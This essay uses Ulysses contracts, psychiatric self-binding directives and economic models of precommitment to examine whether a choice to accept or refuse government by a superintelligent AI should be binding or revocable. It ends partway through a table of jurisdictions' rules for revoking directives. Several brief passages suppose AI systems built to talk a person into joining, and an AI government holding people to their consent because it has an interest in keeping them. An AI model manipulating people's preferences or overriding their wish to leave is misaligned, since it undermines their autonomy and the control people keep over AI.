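# Ulysses contracts and advance directives as models for binding or revocable choices about AI government

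## What is a Ulysses contract, and how could one apply to AI government?

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person asks others to hold them to a present choice even if they later object. The name refers to the Greek hero Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin), who ordered his sailors to tie him to the ship's mast and ignore him if he begged for release. In psychiatry, the term covers documents in which people with recurring illness ask for treatment that they expect to refuse once they fall ill. Such arrangements are a form of precommitment, which is any act by which a person limits or penalises their own later options.

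The same device could apply to a choice that no one has yet faced. If a superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of reasoning) came to govern some or all people, a person might want to accept or refuse its government, and to settle in advance whether they could reverse that choice. Very little has been published on this exact case, but psychiatrists, lawyers and ethicists have argued since the 1980s about choices that bind a later self, and a few legal systems have put such choices into practice. Conclusions about AI government drawn from their work are inferences that hold only as far as the two situations are alike.

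### The myth and its parts

In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (in the 1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Odysseus about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier listeners. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should tie him upright to the mast and add more rope if he pleads with them. Odysseus repeats the warning to his men and orders them to tie him up. If he begs to be freed, he tells them, "bind me more tightly still" (in the Perseus Digital Library version). When the song begins, he longs to hear more and signals with his brows for the men to free him. Two of them get up and tighten the ropes while the others row. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

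Every later Ulysses contract has the parts of this episode in some form. Odysseus makes his choice before the song affects him, when he knows what to expect. He predicts a temptation that will change what he wants. His crew enforces the choice, under orders to refuse his later pleas and add more rope if he makes them. They release him when the danger is past.

Some details make the arrangement work better than most real ones could. The wax keeps the crew from hearing the song, so it cannot tempt the men who enforce the agreement. It also keeps them from hearing any good reason Odysseus might give for untying him. They release him once the ship is far enough from the island, which any sailor can judge without assessing the captain's state of mind. The passage is also short, so a mistake about the ropes would do him little harm.

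The Sirens tempt Odysseus with knowledge, singing that whoever listens goes on his way a wiser man. The Dickinson College Commentaries compare this with the knowledge that bards deliver elsewhere in the poem, and read Circe's advice as a way to experience the Sirens' power without penalty. An AI government might tempt people with better medicine or wiser decisions, and its offer might be honest. Odysseus had evidence that the Sirens' offer was bad, from Circe's warning and the bones of their victims. Nobody has evidence of that kind about AI government, so anyone who bound themselves against it would be acting on a much less certain prediction.

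### Ordinary directives and self-binding directives

An advance directive is a document that records a person's medical choices for when they can no longer decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* separates directives that only name a surrogate, someone to decide on the patient's behalf, from living wills, which contain instructions for the surrogate. A patient might use a living will to ask doctors not to prolong their life in a persistent vegetative state. The usual argument for following a living will is that it respects the patient's autonomy. The patient cannot choose now but did choose earlier, with these circumstances in mind, which philosophers call precedent autonomy. An unconscious patient has no present wish that could conflict with the document.

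A psychiatric advance directive is an advance directive for mental health care, usually written between episodes of illness. A self-binding directive is one that asks for treatment or admission even if the person refuses it when ill. According to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, these directives are useful in bipolar and psychotic disorders, where the ability to decide comes and goes and people can foresee that they will refuse help in a crisis. The psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt during a severe episode. She has since written an agreement that requests hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy even if she is unwilling at the time, as Gergel (2022) reports in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*.

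Doctors following an ordinary directive typically act for a patient who cannot express a decision, but under a self-binding directive they act against what the patient is telling them at that moment. In an interview for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), a person with bipolar disorder openly accepted this and compared compulsory treatment under such a document to "Ulysses who lets himself be tied down."

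Definitions of a Ulysses contract differ on whether it applies only once the person has lost the ability to decide. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* quotes two definitions. Claire Henderson and her colleagues describe a request for care during a future period of incapacity, even if the person objects at the time. Ryan Spellecy describes a commitment to a course of treatment that the person suspects they will later not be "willing or able" to follow, which includes cases where the person can still decide but no longer wants the treatment. Someone who changes their mind about AI government may be entirely able to decide, and in that case only Spellecy's broader definition fits.

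Four terms describe the working of any such document.

*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular decision. A person can have it for one decision and lack it for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who can no longer make very complex medical decisions but still makes everyday decisions perfectly well.

*Activation* is the point at which an earlier directive starts to govern decisions. In England and Wales, as *Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy* explains, a person's advance refusal of treatment takes effect if they later lack the capacity to make the decision. A self-binding directive may instead name early warning signs of illness as its trigger. This lets doctors step in sooner, but the directive may then take effect while the person can still decide.

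*Revocation* is a person's cancelling of their own earlier choice. Self-binding directives differ most from other kinds in this respect because, as Potthoff and colleagues explain, the person cannot revoke one in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

*Override* is someone else's decision not to follow a valid directive. Countries differ on who may do this and why. Scholten and colleagues note that professionals in Germany, unlike those in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, may not override a psychiatric directive for the patient's welfare.

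Revocation, in which the person who gave an instruction withdraws it, is easily confused with override, in which others set it aside. Odysseus tried to revoke his order when he signalled for release, but he had ruled that out beforehand. If the ship had begun to sink and the crew had cut him loose on their own judgement, they would have overridden his order. Similarly, doctors who treat a protesting patient under her self-binding directive are following the directive, and they would override it if they sent her home.

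### AI government and the reasons to refuse it

AI government means a superintelligent AI making decisions that bind the people under it. A ministry whose officials use AI software and remain answerable for the results is not an AI government. No AI government exists today, and nobody knows whether one ever will.

A person might refuse such a government because they fear it would rule badly. The more difficult case is refusing an AI that would rule well, even by the person's own standards. The best-known attempt to define ruling well in this sense is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second sense his volition. He proposes that a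 superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists the improvements for a single person as knowing more, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. A person's idealised values are what they would want after these improvements.

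Neither text offers this as a plan for the near future. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point that an AI could later rewrite, and the Arbital summary calls it too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at machine intelligence. It is still a useful best case, because someone who could reasonably refuse this AI could also reasonably refuse a worse one.

One reason to refuse is that the proposal extrapolates humanity together, so its result may serve most people's idealised values and not those of a particular person. Yudkowsky accepts this risk for himself, imagining that he is among the 5 per cent whose philosophy works out to pure libertarianism while the majority has chosen otherwise. He also considers giving each person their own extrapolated wish, but rejects it as a starting point because a collective process could later choose an individual one, but never the reverse. His design would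 therefore give people an exit only if extrapolated humanity wanted there to be one.

Even if the AI really did serve the idealised values of the person who refuses, she might be unable to tell. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to that person. People would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation but find a long-distance one incomprehensible, so they would have to take it on trust that the wishes were their own.

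She might also simply want to make her own decisions. Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this. He writes that among humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people guess badly at one another's deeper wishes and are too fond of meddling, and he does not extend the rule directly to a superintelligence. But elsewhere in the essay he denies that he would owe the AI's conclusions any deference, because he needs to make his own decisions to grow up. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that some of his most painful memories are of times when others "thought they knew better than me" and acted on his behalf.

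A defender of the proposal can reasonably reply that the AI would also extrapolate the wish to decide for oneself. If the woman's idealised self would still refuse, a faithful AI must give that refusal weight. If her idealised self would accept, she is in Fred's position and is asking for the wrong box. But this shows at most that her refusal is a mistake, and an adviser does not gain authority over people by being right. The disagreement is about whether consent matters only as a sign of what is good for a person, or also as a condition on who may rule them. On the second view, which is the usual one in medicine for patients who have capacity, a refusal of AI government counts even when it is unwise.

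### Four cases and two siblings

A person can consent to live under AI government (opt in) or refuse to (opt out). The person can make either choice binding or leave it revocable, which gives four cases.

Suppose that AI government becomes available where a woman and her brother live. She refuses it, but ten years later she asks to join. He consents to it as soon as it is available, but some years later he asks to leave. What should happen to them depends on the terms they chose at the start.

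| Case | The choice now | The result of a later request to change |
|---|---|---|
| Binding refusal | The sister refuses and asks others to hold her to it | She stays outside, although she now wants to join |
| Revocable refusal | The sister refuses and keeps the power to change her mind | She may join |
| Binding consent | The brother accepts and gives up the power to leave | He stays under AI government, although he now objects |
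| Revocable consent | The brother accepts and keeps the power to leave | He may leave |

Only the binding versions are Ulysses contracts. A revocable choice may still carry conditions, such as a waiting period, without becoming one.

The siblings could have very different reasons for changing course. The sister may have watched the AI govern for a decade and concluded that her fears were wrong. That would be a considered change of mind, a lasting change that she reached while she had decision-making capacity and without manipulation. Or she may have spent the decade talking to AI systems built to win her over. That might be a passing shift, a temporary or induced change of preference that she would disown on reflection. Her request to join could sound the same in either case.

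The siblings' choices also follow different models. The sister's binding refusal resembles the Ulysses myth because she shuts out something she expects to find attractive later. The brother's binding consent is closer to a self-binding directive, in which a person agrees in advance that others may decide for them over their objection. An argument for one choice may therefore not support the other. English law distinguishes between the medical versions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people can refuse treatment in advance but cannot give advance consent to it.

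Both comparisons break down because a commitment about AI government might have no end point. Odysseus leaves the island behind, and a psychiatric patient can recover and then say whether she wanted the treatment. But the sister could keep hearing the AI's offer for the rest of her life, and the brother might never again be able to judge AI government from outside. Both would also need an enforcer, as Odysseus needed his crew. The sister would need someone able to hold her to her refusal, and perhaps a world without artificial general intelligence to live in, while the brother's most likely enforcer is the AI itself.

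### Individual choices and a pact for all humanity

Writers in online discussions of AI risk have used the same myth to propose a much larger Ulysses pact, in which humanity as a whole binds itself over AI. In their version, the song is the appeal of AI progress, with its breakthroughs and rewards, and the ropes are limits that people adopt while they still can. The hope is to enjoy the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers. Such a pact concerns how, and how fast, anyone develops powerful AI, whereas the siblings' choice arises only after someone has built an AI that could govern.

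The justification also differs. Odysseus can order his crew to tie him up because he is the one who will be bound, and Jamison's agreement has force for the same reason. A pact for humanity would also bind people who voted against it and people not yet born, so its supporters need an argument about legitimate collective decisions as well as one about self-control. The myth includes a small example of deciding for others, since Odysseus tells the sailors about Circe's warning but decides for them that they will wear the wax.

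Collective and individual choices can still affect each other. Yudkowsky guesses that the system that replaced his proposed starting point would include a bill of rights, which might bind every later system "even if we change our minds later". If those rights included a right of exit, the brother could withdraw from any contract he had signed. If a pact kept superintelligent AI from ever existing, neither sibling would have a choice to make about being governed by it.

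## When is it rational to bind a later self?

A person has reason to bind herself when she expects to choose worse later than she would now. Economists began to model this in the 1950s, mostly with examples about saving and spending, and have since worked out when limiting one's own future choices does more good than harm. What follows about the sister who refuses AI government and the brother who accepts it is inferred from their work, which was not about AI government.

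### Why people abandon their own plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will keep to it if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that she generally will not. The weight people give a future pleasure depends on both its calendar date and its distance from the present. Someone might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is equally strong all year, but the distance shrinks as the day approaches. If a person discounts for distance at a constant rate, the relative weight of any two future dates never changes, and she keeps to her plan. In his model, no other pattern of discounting has this property. He thought most people instead start out overvaluing whatever is closest.

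Later economists express this with a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U = u(now) + β × [δ·u(1) + δ²·u(2) + δ³·u(3) + …]

Here u(1) is a person's satisfaction one period from now, u(2) is her satisfaction two periods from now, and so on. The number δ is an ordinary discount for each period of waiting. The number β, between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on all future satisfaction. A person with β = 1 has no bias towards the present, and the bias grows as β falls.

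Suppose that β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and that a woman will choose between 16 units of satisfaction on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday both lie in the future, so she values them at 8 and 15 and plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and counts in full, while the 30 still counts as 15, so she takes the 16, even though she has learned nothing new. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, get the same reversal from the same payoffs with a different discount formula. They point out that the reversal is not irrational as economists define the word, since she always picks what she prefers at the time.

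Economists call such reversals dynamic inconsistency, which need not involve impatience. Shefrin (2025) includes cases in which people decide what risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold. These cases are closer than impatience to what might happen to someone living beside an AI government.

People also differ in whether they see a reversal coming. A naive person expects her later self to share her present priorities, while a sophisticated person knows that it will not. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, illustrate the difference with a report that takes more effort the longer its writer leaves it. Suppose the report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, and effort today feels twice as heavy as effort later (β = 0.5). On Thursday the naive writer compares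 a felt effort of 2 that day with 1.5 on Friday, and puts the report off. On Friday she compares 3 with 2.25 and puts it off again. The sophisticated writer knows on Thursday that she would delay again on Friday, so she is choosing between 2 today and 2.25 on Saturday, and she starts work on Thursday.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated person's cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible, however long the task, while a naive person's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Someone who knows about her bias but underestimates it can do as badly as a naive person. But when the task is to collect rewards instead of avoiding costs, a sophisticated person may end up with a tiny fraction of what she could have had, while a naive person always gets at least the fraction β.

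Strotz describes two strategies for a person who foresees that her preferences will reverse. She can precommit, or she can choose the best plan among those she would actually follow. He thought precommitment was better for anyone certain about the future. He thought people did not use it more because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will arise, and will give something up to keep their options open.

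### Which self to side with

Present bias explains why a later self may choose badly, but Ulysses's sailors still need a way to decide which of his orders to obey. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

The economist Thomas Schelling begins *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his severed leg with a hot iron. Ahab knows what is about to happen and what an untreated wound would do to him, but he begs them to stop. They ignore him, and hardly anyone who watches the film thinks they did wrong.

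Schelling is interested in cases where a person wants now to frustrate what he will want later, like a hotel guest who asks for a room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie. If such a person asks his friends for help and later releases them from their promise, Schelling asks, "how do we decide which side we are on?" Ordinary changes of mood don't raise this question. Someone with no appetite after breakfast can still plan dinner sensibly, because she wants her evening preferences to govern the evening.

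Many cases seem easy to Schelling at first, but he comes to doubt his confidence. Friends side with the sober man who asked them to keep his car keys, partly because they will have to explain themselves to him in the morning. Schelling thinks about early rising only when he is awake, so he doesn't hear from the self that would rather stay in bed. He had also assumed that if he were Ahab, he would thank the sailors for holding him down while his leg was cauterized, but he came to question whether those thanks would prove anything. If someone hurts one person to save another, the second person's thanks do not show that it was right. A grateful Ahab might even withdraw his thanks on hearing that the other leg needed the same treatment. Schelling concludes that he cannot weigh an hour of agony against a life, and that he is taking sides when he prefers the Ahab who wants to live.

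This is a problem for anyone who hopes the siblings' later feelings will settle the matter. If others hold the sister to her refusal and she is eventually glad they did, her approval comes from the self that they helped to prevail.

In Schelling's 1982 account, American courts mostly do not try to decide which of a person's selves is authentic. A guest at a weight-loss resort cannot authorise the management to keep him there once he asks to leave. A legal promise must be made to someone else, so a vow, or promise to oneself, has no legal force. A recruit can bind himself to the army, but only because the army has its own interest in keeping him. When lawmakers protect people from their impulses, they mainly use delay, which stops an impetuous self that gains control briefly but not one that lasts. Schelling regrets that few people have discussed whether the power to make legally binding vows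 would do people good, which he treats as an empirical question. He does not argue that courts should enforce vows.

The sister's binding refusal is a vow in this sense, since she promises it only to herself. The brother's consent looks more like enlistment, because the AI could receive his promise and might have an interest in holding him to it. Courts refuse to enforce even some promises made to others. Strotz asks whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and notes that common-law courts have typically refused to enforce contracts close to this. He compares the question with whether a people may vote itself into a dictatorship.

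The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), is more concerned with what counts as self-binding at all. He sees it as a way for someone with a weak will to achieve indirectly what a fully rational person would do directly, and he sets five conditions:

- The person acts now in order to make a particular later decision more likely.
- If the act changes her later options, it must remove at least one of them.
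- It sets some process going in the outside world, so a private resolution is not enough.
- It meets less resistance in her now than the later decision would have met without it.
- It is something she does, and not merely something she leaves undone.

By these standards, a sister who declines AI government binds herself if she gives a friend the legal power to block any later application, but not if she only resolves never to change her mind.

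Elster also proposed a test for identifying the authentic self, which Schelling reports in a footnote. Typically one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the episode at hand. Elster takes the planner to be the authentic self. The test works for drinkers and smokers, but it would not help with the sister. She may be thinking further ahead when she asks to join, after watching the AI govern for ten years, than she was when she refused.

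### The cost of each mistake

A person can ask which mistake would hurt her more even if nobody can say which of her selves is authentic. Suppose she might later ask to reverse her choice. Let p be the chance that such a request would come from a passing shift rather than a considered change of mind. Let D be the harm of acting on a passing shift, and C the harm of being held to her original choice after a considered change of mind.

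If she stays free to revoke her choice, her expected harm from a request is p × D. If she binds herself, it is (1 − p) × C. Binding is therefore better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + D)

The chance that she will make a request at all drops out, because it multiplies both sides equally.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that C = 3 and D = 2, which gives a threshold of 3/5, or 0.6. If she thinks 70 per cent of the requests she might make would be passing shifts, the expected harm is 0.9 if she binds herself and 1.4 if she stays free, so she should bind herself. At 50 per cent, the figures are 1.5 and 1, so she should stay free.

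D depends heavily on whether she could undo the mistake. If the sister joined on a whim but could leave a month later, D might be only 0.5, and the threshold would rise to about 0.86. If joining changed her so much that she could never again want to leave, D might be 12, and the threshold would fall to 0.2. C likewise depends on how long the binding lasts.

The formula assumes that the binding would hold and that nobody can tell the two kinds of request apart when one arrives. It also allows only two policies, complete binding and complete freedom.

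### When a partial limit is best

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) drops that last assumption. In its model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Just before she decides, she learns how badly she needs money today, θ. Her earlier self, who sets the rules, wants her to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure her satisfaction from spending and from savings. She will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), because she undervalues the future.

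Only she knows θ. If others could verify it, her earlier self could write a rule for every level of need and avoid the problem. If her need never varied, the earlier self should fix her spending in advance, and if β were 1, the earlier self should leave her free. Amador and colleagues find that when she has both temptation and private information, the best rule is often a simple floor on saving, above which she may do as she likes.

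The reason is that a tempted person with need θ chooses exactly as an untempted person with need θ/β would. Suppose that β is 0.8 and that her need can never exceed 1.5. If her need is 1, she spends like an untempted person with a need of 1.25, which is a need she could really have had. If her need is 1.3, she spends like an untempted person with a need of about 1.63, which is above the maximum. Once her need passes 1.2, no genuine need could justify what she would choose, and her earlier self gains nothing by allowing it. The best floor begins to bind somewhat below that point and tightens as temptation grows.

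Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's results in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*. They showed that the best rule can include money-burning, a purely wasteful penalty, in some cases where the original paper had ruled it out.

The model suggests that the siblings should forbid only requests that no foreseeable circumstance would justify. The sister might allow herself to use an AI government's medicine, or even to live under that government for a year, but rule out joining permanently if she can't think of a situation in which she would need to give up the power to leave.

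The argument for a floor assumes that her need has an upper limit. Amador and colleagues also consider a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and in which very large needs are rare but never negligible. The lower the distribution's exponent, the more common extreme needs are. When β is 0.8, she should leave herself completely free if the exponent is below 5 and fix her spending entirely if it is 5 or higher. It may be better to stay free in a choice about AI government, since someone who refuses today can hardly set an upper limit on how good a reason to join might later appear, such as a cure for her child's illness.

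Governments that are tempted to overspend face a similar trade-off. Halac and Yared extend the model to them, starting from the fact that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every contingency. They also let economic shocks persist. A lasting shock is more like the sister's situation than a need that vanishes after one period, because a considered change of mind also lasts.

A waiting period is another partial limit, and in the earlier example it can lead to less expected harm than either binding or freedom. With C = 3, D = 2 and p = 0.6, binding and freedom each have an expected harm of 1.2. Suppose that four out of five passing shifts fade during the wait, and that the delay causes a harm of 0.5 when the change of mind is a considered one. The expected harm is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44. The advantage would disappear if the passing shifts outlasted the delay, as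 they might if an AI kept renewing them.

### What people do with commitment devices

Field experiments show that some people want to bind themselves and can benefit from it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had set. Of these, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the people who received the offer than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed a bias towards the present were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if they knew about the bias and wanted protection from it.

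Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a more demanding account, also in the Philippines. Clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for failing to do so. Offering this account raised average bank savings about four times as much as offering one that only restricted withdrawals. Yet 55 per cent of the clients who took the contract defaulted. Her data best fitted the explanation that they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their temptation.

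The woman who must choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday could easily make this mistake. Suppose she believes her β is 0.52 when it is really 0.5. She expects that on Tuesday she will value the 30 at 15.6, so a penalty of 0.5 for taking the 16 seems just large enough to make her wait. When Tuesday comes, she values the 30 at only 15. She takes the 16, loses 0.5 to the penalty and ends up with 15.5, instead of the 16 she would have had with no commitment.

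People may also accept a commitment without clearly understanding their own weaknesses. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants. The researchers offered contracts that penalized people for missing a target and paid them nothing extra for meeting it. Many people accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who took a contract to visit the gym more often also took one to visit it less often, which is hard to explain as self-knowledge. Information that made participants more aware of their present bias reduced demand for the contracts. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance.

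A person's wish to be bound is fairly weak evidence that binding would suit her. In the savings experiment, the wish partly reflected a real bias, but some people who took the gym contracts had misjudged themselves or had not thought carefully about the offer.

### A choice made once, without practice

Savers and gym members can consult their past choices. Someone who writes a self-binding directive for bipolar disorder has usually lived through earlier episodes, and can remember what she demanded during them and what she thought of those demands afterwards. Nobody has ever asked to join or leave an AI government, so the siblings have no past reversals from which to estimate p. The gym experiment suggests that people estimate badly even in matters they know well.

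People who bind a later self might also be wrong about which of their decisions is the calm one. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision that prevents impassioned ones. But people might first have to choose about AI government in a period of public alarm or excitement, and someone who reconsidered years later could be calmer.

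Strotz offers a partial remedy. He would trust a person to bind her future spending if the commitment began a couple of years later, because she would then be comparing two distant dates. He worried about commitments that bring immediate pleasure and later burdens. The brother makes that kind of commitment if he signs away his power to leave in return for immediate benefits. A commitment that took effect two years after he signed would be less suspect, but he still wouldn't know what life under the AI would be like.

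The siblings may not have a settled preference to protect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly form their preferences by acting on them, and through the tools they use, including AI systems. After people choose something, they tend to value it more than before and value what they rejected less. This happens most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain, as a first preference about AI government might well be. Each sibling could grow attached to the life he or she had chosen, so years without a request to change would be poor evidence that the first choice was right.

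Binding can still be rational, because D may be very large. The threshold can also be written as D/C > (1 − p)/p. Someone who thinks a later request is equally likely to be a passing shift or a considered change of mind should bind herself only if D is greater than C. If she puts p at 0.3, D must be more than 2.3 times C. Handing an AI permanent power over her could do that much harm, while a stay that she could end the following year probably could not. If she has no idea what p is, she could bind herself for a few months and note what she asks for in that time and what she thinks of it afterwards. She would then have some experience of her own reversals when deciding about a longer commitment.

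## How do psychiatric self-binding directives work in practice?

Unlike the siblings, people who write self-binding directives can usually draw on earlier crises. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a woman with bipolar disorder it calls Jessica. As far as the researchers know, it is the first case report on the use of such a directive. They interviewed Jessica before she wrote her directive, soon after she finished it, and again almost a year after doctors had detained her in hospital.

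### Writing the directive while well

Jessica is in her fifties and has two dependent children. She had been in hospital four times before the study, once involuntarily. She was about to start a new job and wanted to be treated early enough to keep it if she fell ill again, but she knew she might refuse to go into hospital once she was ill.

Jessica drafted the document online with an independent facilitator. They then met her psychiatrist and a member of her family to complete it, but Jessica was depressed that day. She still had the capacity to decide about her care, yet she found it hard to imagine getting better or to think of different ways a crisis might turn out. The group postponed the meeting until she had recovered. The finished document includes a note in her own words that she was less depressed and thinking more clearly.

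A capacity test alone would not have detected this problem, and it could also miss how public alarm affects a person's choice about AI government.

Laws differ on whether anyone must check capacity at this stage. *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reviews the statutes of eleven jurisdictions. In the Netherlands, an independent expert must certify that the writer has capacity, and clinicians must approve the document. Virginia requires a certificate only from people who consent to treatment over their own later objection. In the Australian state of Victoria, where directives have little legal force, a witness need only confirm that the writer appears to understand the document. Gloeckler and colleagues find the Dutch check reasonable because others may later enforce the document against the writer. They are less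 convinced by Scotland's rule, which also requires a certificate of capacity even though people there cannot bind themselves.

Jessica's document included a *personalised capacity assessment*, in which a patient describes how she thinks, talks and behaves once she has lost the ability to decide about her care. It gives doctors who have never met her more specific signs to look for than the general criteria for capacity do. Jessica told the researchers that mania made her agitated, talkative and likely to say whatever was on her mind, while depression made her passive. The signs of mania listed in her document included heavy spending, sleeplessness and inviting "random people" into her life.

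In other parts of the document, she asked to be admitted to hospital if she became severely manic, described the risks of leaving her at home, and named drugs she could tolerate. She advised against the antipsychotic olanzapine because it made her gain weight and she knew she would stop taking it. A Dutch self-binding directive must also state how long the compulsory care may last, when it must stop, and how long the directive remains valid.

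### Activation and treatment over objection

A directive has no effect until someone decides that the circumstances it describes have arrived, and this can be hard to judge. For a Dutch study also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, Scholten and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had legally enforceable directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One person had written a directive that allowed for "a bit of excitement", but found it hard to say where normal high spirits ended and mild mania began. Another remembered her sister calling the clinic to warn that she was becoming ill. The staff answered that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that her sister had been right.

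Relatives may also have their own motives for invoking a directive. A professional in the German study by Potthoff and colleagues worried that someone might do so during a family quarrel. Participants wanted a second, independent psychiatrist to help assess capacity. They saw a risk that a doctor could wrongly find or wrongly deny capacity, either when the directive took effect or when the person asked to revoke it after the crisis.

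Compulsory treatment then needs legal approval. In the Netherlands this can take more than four weeks, according to Scholten and colleagues, although a person can become acutely ill within days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient who, everyone including the court agreed, had to be treated at once. The authorisation was due within three days but did not come in time. The researchers support a faster procedure in which the treating psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

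In England and Wales, two doctors and an approved mental health professional, often a specialist social worker, must agree that detention is necessary and lawful. They can consider a directive when deciding but do not have to follow it.

Jessica relapsed after completing her document. At first she agreed with it and was willing to plan her care with the staff. As her mania grew worse, she rejected it, saying that she had written it while depressed and that her present wishes should count instead. This was partly true, because the first meeting had taken place while she was depressed. Stephenson and colleagues report that the clinicians did not seem to find the dispute very difficult, and suggest that this was because the document contained her note about having recovered, her own description of mania and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity when she wrote it.

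The sister who refused AI government could also argue that she had signed her refusal in a panic. Others could judge that claim more easily if someone independent had recorded her state of mind when she signed.

Jessica dealt with at least thirteen professionals in the lead-up to her compulsory admission. Her electronic records carried an alert that staff must read the document, but only two of the professionals, both psychiatrists from a team with links to the study, referred to it in planning her treatment. Similarly, a Dutch patient had asked in her directive for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team did not tell the ward about the directive until a week later.

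### Review and amendment

In October 2023, after recovering, Jessica still endorsed the document she had written when well. She wanted professionals to follow it even if she contradicted it when ill, and compared mania to another personality taking over. She was pleased that at least some staff had taken it seriously.

She kept the self-binding part but needed new emergency contacts after a bereavement. The assessment for detention had also frightened her, partly because so many people came into her home, and she asked that staff call the police only if necessary.

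Stephenson and colleagues connect Jessica's approval with the "thank you" theory of involuntary treatment, which holds that coercion can be justified if a patient needs treatment, loses capacity, and approves of the coercion after regaining it. They argue that Jessica's case strengthens the theory because she also asked for the treatment in advance. Because of her request, nobody had to guess whether she would be grateful. But Schelling's doubt about a grateful Ahab still applies, since Jessica was well both when she made the request and when she gave her approval. The doctors might also have detained her without the document, so this one case cannot show that the document changed what happened.

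Directives can improve with use. One Dutch participant said she learned more every time she fell ill, and could then specify which drugs she did and did not want. Others worried that people fail to update their directives, which may then no longer match their wishes. The siblings could not revise a permanent choice about AI government in this way.

### Where the law guides and where it binds

A directive can be binding in two senses. The law may require clinicians to follow it, or may hold the writer to it when she objects.

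German clinicians must respect a valid refusal of treatment in a psychiatric directive, even if the patient is in hospital involuntarily. As a result, some German doctors have had to care for people detained as a danger to others without being able to treat their illness. In every other jurisdiction that Gloeckler and colleagues reviewed, clinicians can override a psychiatric directive when the patient is a danger to herself. But Scholten and colleagues point out that German law does not let people order their own involuntary treatment under conditions they set. It also sets no formal requirements for revoking a directive. A German directive therefore strongly protects its writer from being overruled by her doctors but does little to stop her from changing her mind. It is closer to a refusal of AI government that others must respect but the person can revoke than to one that binds the person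 who made it.

The Netherlands and Washington State hold the writer of a directive to her advance consent. Both require her to state what should activate the directive. In Washington, she may choose a trigger that does not depend on losing capacity, so others could enforce the directive against her while she can still decide.

Most other places give directives less force. In Victoria they only guide treatment, and the psychiatrist makes the final decision. India and Scotland have clear procedures for overriding them. In England and Wales, Switzerland and Virginia, clinicians may override them to give emergency treatment to patients admitted involuntarily. Northern Ireland and New South Wales have no legal provisions for psychiatric directives.

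The table sets out what Gloeckler and colleagues found about changing or revoking a directive in the nine jurisdictions that provide for one.

| Jurisdiction | Legal force | Rules for changing or revoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | Guides treatment | The writer cannot amend it and must make a new one; revocation needs a signature, a date and a witness |
| India | Clinicians can seek to override it | The writer cannot amend it; she may replace it once three months have passed since she made it |
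| Scotland | Clinicians can override it | In writing |
| England and Wales | Clinicians can override it in an emergency | No formal requirements |
| Switzerland | Clinicians can override it in an emergency | In writing or by destroying the document (the rule for advance directives in general) |
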